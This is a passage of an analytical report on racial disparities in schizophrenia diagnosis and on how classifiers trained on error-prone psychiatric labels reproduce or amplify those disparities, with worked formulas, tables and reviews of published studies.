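After the neighborhood adjustment, the difference between Black and white participants was no longer statistically significant, but the best estimate is still that Black participants had about two and a half times the odds of white participants. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, but it also includes the original 3.49 and values far above it.

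Much of the loss of significance comes from the wider interval. The upper limit was 6.5 times the lower limit before the adjustment and almost 16 times after it. Even if the odds ratio had stayed at 3.49, an interval that wide would have run from about 0.9 to 14, and the result would not have been significant. The interval probably widened because Black and white Americans tend to live in different neighborhoods, which leaves few people whose data can separate the effects of race and place. The estimates were already imprecise before the adjustment because only 457 of the participants were Black.

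The adjustment also can't show how much of the gap is misdiagnosis, because the odds ratios fit two explanations. If poor neighborhoods make people ill, the additional cases among Black participants are real cases with a known cause. Anglin and colleagues favor this reading and connect the higher prevalence to inequities associated with structural racism. UChicago Medicine's *Social vulnerability linked with mental health and substance use disorders* reports a 17-fold increase in schizophrenia spectrum disorders associated with social vulnerability in data from the same survey. But interviewers might also misread people from poor neighborhoods more often, for example by treating a reasonable fear of the police as a delusion, and the adjustment would then shrink the gap by removing errors.

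### Room for error in the interviews

The survey's interviewers knew or could guess the race of most participants. *Mental and Substance Use Disorders Prevalence Study*, by Guyer, Ringeisen and colleagues, reports that they held two-thirds of the household interviews by video and the rest by phone. They used video because some signs of schizophrenia, such as disorganized speech or flattened emotion, have to be observed, but it also showed them the participant's face. In Cincinnati, interviewers who could see the patient and used an earlier SCID reproduced nearly the whole racial gap that the blinded experts did not find.

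In the study by Guyer and colleagues, supervisors reviewed recordings of 10% of the interviews and found major problems in 4% of those. Every few months, all the interviewers rated the same recording, and they agreed on the diagnosis more than 90% of the time. These checks can catch an interviewer who departs from the others, but high agreement doesn't rule out a bias that the interviewers share.

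To save time, the team shortened the SCID so that it asked about major depressive episodes in the past year only. The shortened interview therefore could not distinguish schizoaffective disorder from schizophrenia, although Guyer and colleagues state that it did distinguish mood disorders from both. In Cincinnati, information about Black patients' past mood symptoms seemed to go missing, so an interview that asks fewer questions about those symptoms may be more prone to the same mistake.

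The third premise requires many such mistakes. Suppose that 1.2% of each group really had a schizophrenia spectrum disorder and that the interviewers made no errors with white participants. To reach 4.1% among Black participants, they would have had to wrongly diagnose about 2.9% of those without the disorder. All of these errors could have occurred among the 9.3% with psychotic symptoms. Because the disorder is rare, even this low error rate would mean that about 70% of the interviewers' diagnoses in Black participants were wrong. If they wrongly diagnosed 1% of unaffected Black participants instead, the true rate would be about 3.1%, and error would account for roughly a third of the gap.

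Surveys of rare disorders can produce errors of this size. Guyer and colleagues describe an earlier national survey in which interviewers without clinical training asked fixed questions about delusions and hallucinations. Based on a clinical review of the answers, the estimated lifetime rate of psychosis outside mood disorders was 1.5%. When a mental health professional interviewed participants with the SCID, the estimate fell to 0.3%.

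The sample is another source of doubt. After refusals at each of three stages, the overall response rate was 3.7%. The team weighted the results to match the national population in age, race, education and other characteristics, but weighting cannot fully correct for people who refused for reasons connected with their illness. Anglin and colleagues also covered only households. The wider survey separately sampled prisons, psychiatric hospitals and homeless shelters, where about 28% of residents were Black, compared with 12.5% in households. Leaving out these places could miss more illness among Black Americans than among white Americans, in which case the household figures would understate the racial gap.

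### A California birth cohort and the reply to it

Before this survey, *From Womb to Neighborhood* judged *Race and risk of schizophrenia in a US birth cohort* (Bresnahan, Begg and colleagues, 2007) to be the strongest evidence of a racial difference in the United States. Bresnahan and colleagues followed 12,094 of the 19,044 children born to women who enrolled during pregnancy at Kaiser Permanente clinics in Alameda County, California, between 1959 and 1966. They tracked schizophrenia spectrum disorders from 1981 to 1997. The rate among African Americans was 3.27 times the rate among whites (confidence interval 1.71 to 6.27). When they adjusted for the family's socioeconomic position at birth, the ratio fell to 1.92 (0.86 to 4.28).

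This study began before anyone was ill, so it avoids comparing patients who reached the same hospital by different routes. The two American studies used different methods, but each found about three times as much illness among Black people, and a smaller, imprecise difference after adjusting for disadvantage. Shared diagnostic errors could also produce this agreement.

Williams and Earl (2007) made that objection in *Race and mental health*, a commentary on the cohort. The cohort's researchers had found possible cases through health care registries and then interviewed almost 60% of them face to face. Williams and Earl argued that misdiagnosis could have entered at both steps, and earlier research suggested that it occurs even when clinicians apply clear criteria. They thought that stereotypes and the social distance between clinician and patient might lead clinicians to interpret similar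 symptoms differently.

They also gave reasons to think that the cohort understated real differences. The families had health insurance, so the study probably left out the poorest people. Black families also have less wealth than white families at the same income, so adjusting for income leaves some disadvantage unaccounted for. The remaining gap of 1.92 could therefore still reflect social causes.

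Two older surveys do not settle how much of the gap is diagnostic error. One, from the 1980s, used interviewers without clinical training. It found slightly higher rates of schizophrenia among Black participants, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for social position. The later survey used clinicians and found more psychosis among Black participants, but its national estimate depended on only 73 clinical interviews.

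### British studies of new cases

British researchers have found larger differences, and their data include a stronger test of the third premise. The AESOP study examined first episodes of psychosis in southeast London, Nottingham and Bristol. *Incidence of schizophrenia and other psychoses in ethnic minority groups* (Fearon, Kirkbride and colleagues, 2006) reports that the study identified 568 people aged 16 to 64 who first contacted mental health services with psychosis between 1997 and 1999. The next table gives new cases per 100,000 people a year and the age- and sex-adjusted ratio of each group's rate to the white British rate.

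| Diagnosis | White British | African-Caribbean | Black African |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 7.2 | 70.7 (9.1 times) | 40.3 (5.8 times) |
| Manic psychosis | 2.2 | 15.5 (8.0 times) | 12.3 (6.2 times) |
| All psychosis | 20.2 | 140.8 (6.7 times) | 80.6 (4.1 times) |

The most common account of misdiagnosis is that clinicians mistake mood disorders for schizophrenia in Black patients. Such mistakes would move patients between rows of the table but leave the total in the bottom row unchanged. If the entire African-Caribbean excess of schizophrenia were mislabelled mania, the true rate of mania would be 79 per 100,000, about 36 times the white British rate. Confusion between the two disorders cannot explain why both are so much more common among African-Caribbean people.

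Clinicians might also inflate the total by diagnosing psychosis in people who have none, for instance by treating unfamiliar religious beliefs as delusions. Fearon and colleagues tried to guard against bias by having a panel of clinicians agree on each diagnosis without knowing the patient's ethnicity. But the panel worked from summaries and interview findings from people who had usually met the patient, and it included the assessor who had written the summary. The blinding was therefore weaker than in Cincinnati, where the diagnosing psychiatrists had no part in the interviews.

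People from minority groups might also have been more likely to contact services when ill. Fearon and colleagues reply that this could explain the gap only if British services missed most white people with equally severe psychosis, which they consider highly unlikely.

Other British studies also found higher rates among Black Caribbean people, but the size of the difference varied. According to *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups*, estimates have ranged from 2.1 to 18.2 times the comparison rate. *Prevalence of psychosis in black ethnic minorities in Britain* summarizes a meta-analysis of English studies in which the average for psychosis was 5.6 times. In east London, *Psychoses, ethnicity and socio-economic status* found a schizophrenia rate 3.1 times as high for Black Caribbean people after adjusting for age, gender and social position. The confidence interval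 of 2.1 to 4.5 excludes 1, unlike the adjusted intervals in the two American studies, so social position as measured in that study did not explain the whole British gap.

Fearon and colleagues cite studies in Jamaica, Trinidad and Barbados that found schizophrenia about as common there as among white people in Britain, and much less common than among African-Caribbean people in Britain. Many researchers conclude that something about life in Britain makes people ill, but the same pattern would appear if British clinicians overdiagnosed schizophrenia in Black patients and Caribbean clinicians did not.

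High rates of schizophrenia among white migrants are harder to attribute to stereotypes of Black patients. In AESOP, white people who were not British, mainly Irish and other Europeans, had 2.5 times the white British rate. *From Womb to Neighborhood* recounts a 1932 study by Ødegård in which Norwegian immigrants to the United States received the diagnosis twice as often as native-born Americans or Norwegians in Norway. Migration or life as an outsider may therefore raise the risk of psychosis, although clinicians can misunderstand white foreigners too.

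### When a second clinician or a different interview changes the diagnosis

In *A Jamaican psychiatrist evaluates diagnoses at a London psychiatric hospital* (1999), Hickling, McKenzie and colleagues looked for misdiagnosis directly. Frederick Hickling, a Black Jamaican psychiatrist, assessed 66 inpatients at the Maudsley Hospital, 42 of them Black, and compared his diagnoses with those of the white British psychiatrists. The British psychiatrists had diagnosed schizophrenia in 55% of the Black patients and Hickling diagnosed it in 52%, so the totals alone showed almost no sign of overdiagnosis.

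Hickling and the British psychiatrists often disagreed about which patients had schizophrenia. Of the 29 Black patients whom either side diagnosed with it, they agreed on only 16. The percentages imply that the British psychiatrists alone diagnosed about seven and Hickling alone about six. If Hickling was always right, the British psychiatrists wrongly diagnosed 7 of the 20 patients without schizophrenia (*a* = 0.35) and missed 6 of the 22 with it (*b* = 0.27). Both error rates are high, but the errors almost cancelled out in the total number of diagnoses.

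Fearon and colleagues cite this study as evidence that misdiagnosis does not explain the high British rates, while Hickling and colleagues stress the poor agreement. Both conclusions follow from the data, because the first concerns the number of diagnoses and the second concerns which patients received them. However, the study was small, and Hickling's judgment was a second opinion, not a proven standard. Hickling and colleagues also warned that the Present State Examination, a structured interview, might overestimate schizophrenia. Its computerized scoring assigned the diagnosis to more patients than Hickling did, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. AESOP used a later version of this interview, but clinicians made the final diagnoses.

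The Dutch researchers Zandi, Havenaar and colleagues tested whether the interview itself could create a gap between groups. *First contact incidence of psychotic disorders among native Dutch and Moroccan immigrants* noted that nobody had checked whether the instruments behind the high rates in immigrants worked equally well across cultures, and compared a standard interview with a version adapted to Moroccan culture. The adapted interview led to fewer schizophrenia diagnoses in Moroccan patients and made no difference for native Dutch patients, according to the summary in *Predictive validity of a culturally informed diagnosis of schizophrenia* (2012). *Effects of a culturally sensitive assessment on symptom profiles* (2017) reports that allowing for cultural differences in how patients present their symptoms substantially reduced the gap in psychosis.

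This is some of the best evidence for the third premise, because changing only the interview removed much of a gap between groups. But an interview that produces fewer diagnoses may also miss real cases. Language and culture may also cause more confusion between Dutch clinicians and Moroccan immigrants than between American clinicians and Black Americans, so the reduction may not be the same size in the United States.

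### Why the records cannot settle the question

Suppose a hospital's records show schizophrenia in 20% of one group of patients and 40% of another. One possible explanation is that 20% of each group has the illness. Clinicians diagnose the first group perfectly, but in the second they also record schizophrenia for a quarter of the patients who don't have it. Another possible explanation is that clinicians make no mistakes and the illness is twice as common in the second group.

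The formula for the recorded share given earlier can be rearranged as

recorded rate = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)π,

where π is the true rate. In the first world, this gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40 for the second group. In the other, it gives 0 + 1 × 0.40 = 0.40. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients in the second group in these two worlds and two more.

| World | True rate | *a* | *b* | Correct schizophrenia diagnoses | Wrong schizophrenia diagnoses | Missed cases | Recorded rate |
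|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All error | 20% | 0.25 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 40% |
| No error | 40% | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Some of each | 25% | 0.20 | 0 | 250 | 150 | 0 | 40% |
| Missed cases | 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 400 | 0 | 100 | 40% |

In the third of the four worlds, 5 points of the 20-point gap are real and 15 are error. In the fourth, the recorded gap is smaller than the true gap. The true rate is not identifiable, meaning the available data do not determine it, because different true rates can produce the same records. Without limits on *a* and *b*, every true rate from 0 to 100% fits the records. More records would not help, because all four worlds produce the same recorded rate of 40%.

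How much of the gap is error depends on an assumption that the records cannot test. If the illness is equally common in both groups, the whole gap is error. Rules that require a model to diagnose both groups at the same rate often rely on this assumption. If clinicians instead have the same error rates with both groups, the true gap is at least as large as the recorded one. For example, if *a* and *b* were both 0.10, the recorded gap of 20 points would imply a true gap of 25.

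Many researchers think the gap reflects both a real difference in illness and diagnostic error. Mark Olfson, one of the researchers on the 2025 household survey, said in Psychiatric Times' *Examining Ethnoracial Disparities in the Prevalence of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (2026) that neighborhood inequities may explain a meaningful part of the difference in illness. He also warned that clinicians more readily diagnose schizophrenia spectrum disorders in Black patients whose symptoms come from a mood disorder or trauma. Both claims can be true, since social conditions could raise the actual rate of illness and misdiagnosis could push the recorded rate higher still.

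### Data that could separate the explanations

Researchers could learn more by re-diagnosing random samples of patients from both groups without knowing their race. Suppose they took 100 patients from the second group with a recorded diagnosis of schizophrenia. If their method were accurate, they would confirm about 50 of the diagnoses in the all-error world, about 62 in the mixed world, and all 100 in both the missed-cases world and the world without errors. To tell the last two apart, they would also need to re-diagnose a sample of patients without the diagnosis. They would find about 17 missed cases per 100 in the missed-cases world and none in the world without errors.

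The Cincinnati study could estimate *a* but not *b*, and only for one hospital. To learn how common the illness is in the whole population, researchers would have to accurately diagnose a sample of people outside hospitals. *From Womb to Neighborhood* notes that no American study of new cases has been representative and large enough while also adjusting for both race-based misdiagnosis and social disadvantage. The household survey filled part of this gap, but it measured existing cases and its interviewers were not blinded.

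Following patients for several years would also help, because some early mistakes show up when a patient has a clear episode of mania or recovers fully between episodes. The follow-up would need new assessments, since a clinician who reads an old diagnosis of schizophrenia may repeat it.

All of these methods require a second diagnosis whose errors do not depend on race. If the second clinicians shared the bias of the first, they would confirm the mistaken diagnoses, and the researchers would conclude that the whole gap was real even if misdiagnosis had caused all of it.

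## What a classifier learns from diagnoses that are wrong more often in one group

A developer without a second diagnosis for comparison has to train on the original labels. If the developer knew the clinicians' error rates for each group, they could predict what the model would learn from those labels with a few lines of algebra.

### The formula

Take all the patients who share the same features, such as age, symptoms and history, and let *q* be the share of them who really have schizophrenia. By the earlier formula for a group's recorded rate, with *q* in place of π, the share of them with a recorded diagnosis is

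*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*q*,

where *a* is the false-positive label rate and *b* the false-negative label rate.

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, usually by first giving each case a score between 0 and 1. With enough records, a well-fitted classifier gives each patient a score equal to the share of similar patients who received the diagnosis. The formula therefore describes the model's scores as well as the clinicians' records. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general version of it.

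The simple version assumes group-dependent noise, meaning that clinicians are equally likely to record schizophrenia for any patient in a given group who doesn't have it, whatever the patient's symptoms. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) make the same assumption in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*.

In the Cincinnati study, *a* was about 0.47 for African American men (the high-error group) and 0.15 for the other patients (the low-error group), who included African American women. The study could not estimate *b*, so this example assumes 0.10 for both groups. The model then learns 0.47 + 0.43*q* for the high-error group and 0.15 + 0.75*q* for the low-error group.

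| True probability of schizophrenia (*q*) | Score, high-error group | Score, low-error group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47% | 15% |
| 10% | 51.3% | 22.5% |
| 25% | 58% | 34% |
| 50% | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

The two groups' scores differ most for patients who don't have the illness and meet at 90% for those who certainly do.

### Where a 50% cut-off falls

Many classifiers flag every patient whose score is above 50%. In the high-error group, the score passes 50% once *q*, the patient's chance of having schizophrenia, passes (0.50 − 0.47)/0.43, or about 7%. In the low-error group, *q* must pass (0.50 − 0.15)/0.75, or about 47%. The model would therefore flag a patient in the high-error group with a 10% chance of schizophrenia but not a patient in the low-error group with a 45% chance.

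To flag only patients whose true probability exceeds 50%, the developer would have to set the cut-off at 68.5% for the high-error group and 52.5% for the other. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives the formula for these cut-offs, (1 − *b* + *a*)/2, which requires knowing both error rates, *a* and *b*.

The 7% figure is very sensitive to *a*, which was estimated from only 17 men. If *a* were 0.26, the lower end of its confidence interval, the model would start flagging men at *q* = 37.5%. If it were 0.69, the upper end, the model would flag every man in the group, including those with no chance of having the illness. Doubling the assumed value of *b* to 0.20 raises the 7% only to 9%.

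A hospital might use the scores only to rank patients, for example to decide whom a specialist sees first. Within either group the ranking is correct, because the score always rises with *q*. Menon and colleagues prove that this kind of error does not change which ranking is best, although it makes any ranking look worse when a developer tests it against the recorded labels. A single list for both groups can be wrong, because a man in the high-error group who certainly doesn't have schizophrenia gets a score of 47%, the same as a patient in the low-error group with a 43% chance of having it.

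### Reproducing the gap and amplifying it

Suppose the features are almost useless for predicting who is ill, so *q* is 10% for every patient in both groups. The table shows the result for 1,000 patients in each group.

| | High-error group | Low-error group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with schizophrenia | 100 | 100 |
| Patients recorded as having it | 513 | 225 |
| Average score | 51.3% | 22.5% |
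| Patients flagged at a 50% cut-off | 1,000 | 0 |

The model's scores reproduce the gap of about 29 percentage points in the labels, but its yes-or-no answers widen the gap to 100 points. Bias amplification is the term for a larger difference between groups in a model's outputs than in its training labels. The model wrongly flags all 900 patients without schizophrenia in the high-error group and misses all 100 patients who have it in the low-error group.

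The training worked as intended. If the model cannot distinguish between patients in a group, it matches the most labels by giving all of them the group's more common label, even when only 51.3% of them have it. A developer could avoid this amplification by reporting scores instead of flags, but the scores would still contain the original 29-point gap.

Better features change the result considerably. The next table varies how well the features identify patients who have schizophrenia. As before, 10% of each group has schizophrenia, and the labels are positive for 51.3% of one group and 22.5% of the other.

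| What the features reveal | Flagged, high-error group | Flagged, low-error group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: *q* is 10% for everyone | 100% | 0% |
| Something: *q* is 2% for 80% of patients, 20% for 12% and 75% for 8% | 20% | 8% |
| Everything: *q* is either 0% or 100% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, the model flags the high-error group two and a half times as often as the other, but the 12-point gap is smaller than the gap in the labels. In the last row, the model classifies every patient correctly, although clinicians gave 47% of the unaffected patients in one group the wrong label. Patients in that group who clearly don't have schizophrenia get a score of 47%, just below the cut-off, so the model classifies them as unaffected.

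That no longer works once *a* exceeds 0.5. Wang and colleagues give an example with a group of 400 people, half of whom are truly negative. The features identify the true class perfectly, but 70% of the negative cases are labeled positive. The classifier that best matches those labels classifies all 400 people as positive. The upper end of the Cincinnati interval for *a* is almost 70%, so a similar result is possible for the men in that study.

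Psychiatric records probably belong near the middle row, because some patients have an unmistakable illness but notes often describe the timing of symptoms poorly.

### When the errors depend on the case

Menon and colleagues (2016) show that the formula still holds under instance-dependent noise, where *a* and *b* vary with the features. The score then no longer follows a straight line as *q* rises, and it may not rise at all.

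A model trained on wrong diagnoses can still be partly right in two situations. If false positives and false negatives are equally likely for any given set of features, and less likely than a correct label, 50% remains the best cut-off. If errors are most common in borderline cases and become rarer as cases become clearer, the model still ranks cases correctly, provided a further technical condition holds. The second pattern is plausible for honest diagnostic mistakes.

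The false diagnoses in nursing homes fit neither pattern. Suppose that among residents without schizophrenia, staff record the diagnosis in 60% of those who take an antipsychotic and 1% of those who don't. A resident who takes the drug and certainly doesn't have schizophrenia gets a score of 60%. If *b* is again 0.10, a resident who doesn't take the drug and has a 50% chance of the illness gets about 46%. The model would rank the two in the wrong order because it has learned that the drug predicts the label.

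If a clinician never asks about mania and then diagnoses schizophrenia, the omission affects both the features and the label, so the notes used to train a model contain nothing that contradicts the diagnosis. The gaps in the Cincinnati emergency records, which were more common for non-white patients, could have this effect.

### Deleting race from the inputs

The example so far assumes that the model can identify each patient's group. Removing race from the data may help, depending on how much the remaining features reveal about it.

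Let *r* be the probability, given those features, that a patient belongs to the high-error group. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) point out in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* that the model then learns an average of what it would have learned for each group, weighted by *r* and 1 − *r*. If *q* depends only on the remaining features, the model behaves as though *a* were 0.47*r* + 0.15(1 − *r*).

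| Probability of belonging to the high-error group (*r*) | Effective *a* | True probability at which the model starts to flag |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.47 | 7% |
| 90% | 0.44 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.31 | 32% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 44% |
| 0% | 0.15 | 47% |

If the remaining features identify a patient's group, deleting the group variable changes almost nothing. If they carry no information about the group, *r* is the same for everyone and equals the high-error group's share of the training data. When that share is a tenth, the model's threshold for flagging a patient is 44% for everyone, which is a large improvement for the high-error group and a small loss for the rest. When the share is half, the threshold is 32% for everyone, and the model wrongly flags many more patients in the low-error group than before. A comparison between the groups would then find no disparity, although the model overdiagnoses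 both.

Clinical notes can reveal a patient's race even after explicit mentions of it are removed. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected nursing notes on about 28,000 patients at a Boston hospital and 30,000 at a New York one. They deleted words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian", and in the New York notes they also deleted neighborhoods and other proxies for race. They trained models on the remaining text to tell Black patients from white ones. The best models had AUCs of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The AUC is the chance that a model rates a random Black patient as more likely to be Black than a random white patient, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

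Some of the clues to race were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Others reflected what the nurses chose to write. Words for bruising, redness and paleness predicted that a patient was white, perhaps because staff notice these signs less often on darker skin. In Boston, "difficult" predicted that a patient was Black, as "demanding" did in New York. One model's prediction changed from Black to white when the researchers added a sentence calling the patient's mother loving and caring. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73.

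Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the redacted notes to 42 physicians, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. This result does not clearly support their conclusion that human experts cannot detect what the models detect, because the researchers had picked four notes that their model got right, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure. The model did no better than the physicians on those ten notes. Still, the physicians described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses, so they would be unlikely to notice a model relying on race.

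Race can also be predicted from other kinds of note. *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research* predicted race and ethnicity from sleep-related keywords alone in notes on 44,244 children, with an average AUC of 0.72. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, examined the internal activity of two language models as they processed hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into thousands of separate features. A single feature distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It responded to the words "African American" but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

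Ahsan and Wallace then increased that feature's activity and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 and 80 percentage points. Increasing a matching feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention partly by how often it produced a yes, so these figures show that the association exists but not how strongly it affects ordinary use. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race. Switching the feature off reduced stereotyping when the models invented short patient histories, but worked less well with real notes.

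Biased labels can make a model give more weight to race. If *q* depends only on the symptoms, knowing the group helps to predict the label only when clinicians' error rates differ between the groups. In medical images, Jones and colleagues found that models trained on biased labels encoded more information about the patient's group when the images contained more of it, while models trained on the original labels showed no significant link. In an experiment on outlining faces, Parikh and colleagues shrank the outlines in a growing share of the women's images. A measure of the distance between men and women in the model's internal representation rose from 0.10 to 0.29.

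### Experiments in which the error stays or spreads

Jones and colleagues tested what happens when the group is hard to identify. They changed a quarter of the positive labels in one group to negative, for eleven combinations of image collection and patient characteristic. Models could identify race from chest X-rays with an AUC of about 0.94, but sex from photographs of the retina with an AUC of only 0.64. Accuracy fell mainly in the mislabeled group when the groups were easy to tell apart, and did not fall significantly in either group when the AUC for identifying them was below 0.9.

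The formula helps to explain why the damage was so small. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.25, even a model given each patient's group would miss only patients whose true probability lay between 50% and 67%. Averaging across groups narrows that range. The damage is much greater for the high-error group in the psychiatric example because its *a* is close to one half.

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test on about 192,000 mammograms. The researchers trained models to recognize dense breast tissue. In one group at a time, they changed the label to "not dense" for 30% of patients in the lower of the two dense categories. Some groups were defined by scanner manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly, and others were random thirds of the data, which it could not identify at all. With the original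 labels, the models detected 91% to 92% of dense images in every group.

| Mislabeled group | Can a model identify the group? | Labels used to set the cut-off | Dense images detected in that group | In the other two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random third | No | Correct | 91% | 91%, 91% |
| A random third | No | Biased | 83% | 83%, 83% |
| Fujifilm (3% of images) | Yes | Correct | 75% | 91%, 91% |
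| Fujifilm (3% of images) | Yes | Biased | 73% | 90%, 91% |
| Hologic (89% of images) | Yes | Correct | 90% | 94%, 94% |
| Hologic (89% of images) | Yes | Biased | 52% | 84%, 83% |

Everyone shared any loss equally when the model could not identify the group, but a small group that the model could identify bore nearly all of the loss.

The drop to 52% came from the cut-off. Stanley and colleagues chose it on a separate validation set so that the model would classify 10% of the images labeled "not dense" as dense. When the labels were biased, many of those images really were dense, so the model's correct answers counted as false alarms. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 10% required a higher cut-off, which made the model miss almost half of the dense Hologic images. A correctly labeled validation set prevented nearly all of this drop, but it helped the small Fujifilm group much less because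 a single cut-off for all patients mostly reflects the majority.

These experiments used missed findings in images, and the mammogram study grouped the images by scanner. Overdiagnosis in psychiatric notes would instead push a model toward false positives. Race is also harder to infer from psychiatric notes than the scanner is from a mammogram, so a model trained on the notes would probably spread part of the error to other groups and keep the rest in the original group.

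### When models amplify bias

The threshold example is a special case of amplification, which researchers had already studied in classifiers generally. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) defines amplification, without reference to groups, as predicting a category more often than it occurs. The paper proves that even the best possible classifier does this when its features are weak and one category is more common. If three-quarters of cases belong to one category and the features barely separate the two, the classifier chooses that category almost every time. In the paper's idealized setting, this amplification disappears when the categories are equally common.

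Some overprediction is avoidable. With too little training data, a common training method gives too much weight to features that are only slightly informative. If most of these features point towards the same category, the model predicts that category too often, even when the two categories are equally common. In the same study, using more training data reduced this effect, and so did removing the overweighted features, which did not lower accuracy.

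Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, measured gaps between groups, as in the psychiatric example. They trained models to sort small images into two categories and created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images. They controlled the bias in the labels by inverting more images in one category than in the other. For most levels of bias, the models' predictions differed more between the groups than the labels did. The models did not amplify bias when the data had none, and they could not when the group completely determined the category.

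Image classifiers amplified bias mainly when the group was easier to recognize than the category, and dampened it when the group was harder to recognize. Race is fairly easy to infer from nursing notes, while psychiatrists often disagree about who has schizophrenia. If the result also holds for notes, models trained on psychiatric diagnoses are likely to amplify bias.

However, Adam and colleagues found that a model dampened the bias in its training data in a simulation with real notes. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 white patients, randomly labeled half as needing a treatment, and made up treatment decisions that favored white patients. They gave the model the redacted notes and told it who needed treatment. A gap of 10 percentage points in the training data produced a gap of 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a gap of 30 produced nearly 10. The researchers suggest that the gap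 shrank because the model inferred race imperfectly.

The cut-off may be another reason. In their example of a 10-point gap, 80% of eligible white patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received the treatment. A model that knew everyone's race and recommended treatment when its predicted probability was above 50% would recommend it to all eligible patients, leaving no gap. If the rates had been 55% and 45%, the same model would have recommended it to every eligible white patient and no eligible Black patient. Amplification therefore depends on both the size of the gap and whether the groups' recorded rates fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

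Training choices also affect amplification, though the advice conflicts. Hall and colleagues found the strongest amplification early in training, when the model had learned to recognize the group but not yet the category. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) analyzes groups of unequal size and finds that models tend to learn the majority's traits first and need more training to learn the minority's. Both results favor longer training. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) finds that stopping early can sometimes reduce amplification, as can tuning the penalty that keeps a model simple. But it defines amplification differently, as a larger gap in error between groups when one model serves both than when each group has its own model.

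Hall and colleagues found that very small and very large models amplified bias more than those in between, and that the penalty setting with the least amplification was not the one with the best accuracy. Developers therefore have to measure amplification in each model, which they can't do if patients' race has been removed from the dataset entirely. A model that doesn't amplify bias may still reproduce the gap in the original labels.

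### Feedback into later diagnoses

A model in use can also change the labels developers use to train its successor. Researchers have demonstrated some of the steps by which this could happen. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a research review, cites a study in which physicians' notes on Black patients had up to 50% higher odds of containing language that cast doubt on the patient's words or stigmatized the patient. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested how nine leading language models respond to such language by changing only the wording of the notes, for example from a patient who "reports" symptoms to one who "insists" on them. The models recommended less thorough care when the wording was stigmatizing.

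Together these findings suggest that one clinician's doubts about a patient can pass through the notes into a model's advice. They do not show that a second clinician would follow the advice or record a different diagnosis because of it. We can model the effect of a changed diagnosis with the earlier example, in which every patient has a 10% chance of schizophrenia.

If clinicians adopt the model's yes-or-no answer for 30% of new patients and diagnose the rest as before, the recorded rate in the high-error group rises from 51.3% to about 66% (0.7 × 51.3% + 0.3 × 100%). In the low-error group it falls from 22.5% to about 16%. The gap between the groups' recorded rates grows from 29 points to 50. A model retrained on the new labels would give the same answers, so the gap would stay at 50 points if clinicians kept using the model's answer for 30% of patients.

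The retrained model would still appear more accurate if it were tested only against recorded diagnoses. It would match 66% of the new labels in the high-error group, up from 51%, and 84% in the low-error group, up from 77.5%, but it would be wrong about exactly the same patients as before.

The result depends on how clinicians use the model. If they relied on a score of 51.3% and recorded schizophrenia in 51.3% of those cases, the recorded rate would not change. If they examined flagged patients more carefully and corrected some false positives, the gap could shrink.

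Copying diagnoses from visit to visit can widen the gap between groups even before a model is trained. Suppose patients without schizophrenia see a different clinician at each of three visits, each clinician judges independently, and any schizophrenia diagnosis stays in the record. In the high-error group, the share of these patients with the diagnosis would rise from 47% after one visit to 72% after two and 85% after three. In the low-error group, it would rise from 15% to 28% and then 39%. Real clinicians read each other's notes and tend to make the same mistakes, so the true increase would probably be smaller. But a developer who labels patients by whether the diagnosis appears anywhere in their records should still expect a higher *a* than a study of single diagnoses would suggest.

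Treatment could reinforce the error too. A patient wrongly diagnosed with schizophrenia may receive an antipsychotic, and a model that uses prescriptions would then count the drug as evidence for the diagnosis. A developer can limit this by using only information recorded before the first diagnosis, although notes from that period may already contain the clinician's suspicions.

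## Psychosis risk calculators and language models tested on psychiatric cases

Researchers in South London have built a risk calculator, a formula that estimates a patient's chance of developing a psychotic disorder, so that staff can offer a specialist assessment before the illness begins. It was trained on clinicians' recorded diagnoses and uses ethnicity as an input. Krakowski, in *Improving psychosis detection and management using precision medicine*, reports that early-detection services at the South London and Maudsley trust, the local mental health provider, had identified only 5% of patients before their first episode of psychosis.

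### Five predictors and a threshold

*Development and Validation of a Clinically Based Risk Calculator* (2017) presented the original version. It drew on the records of patients who received a first diagnosis of a non-psychotic disorder at the trust between 2008 and 2015, fitting the formula to 33,820 patients and testing it on another 54,716. The five predictors are age, gender, ethnicity, first diagnosis and a term that lets the effect of age differ between men and women. The target is the onset of psychosis, but the recorded label is a psychotic disorder that a clinician later entered in the patient's record.

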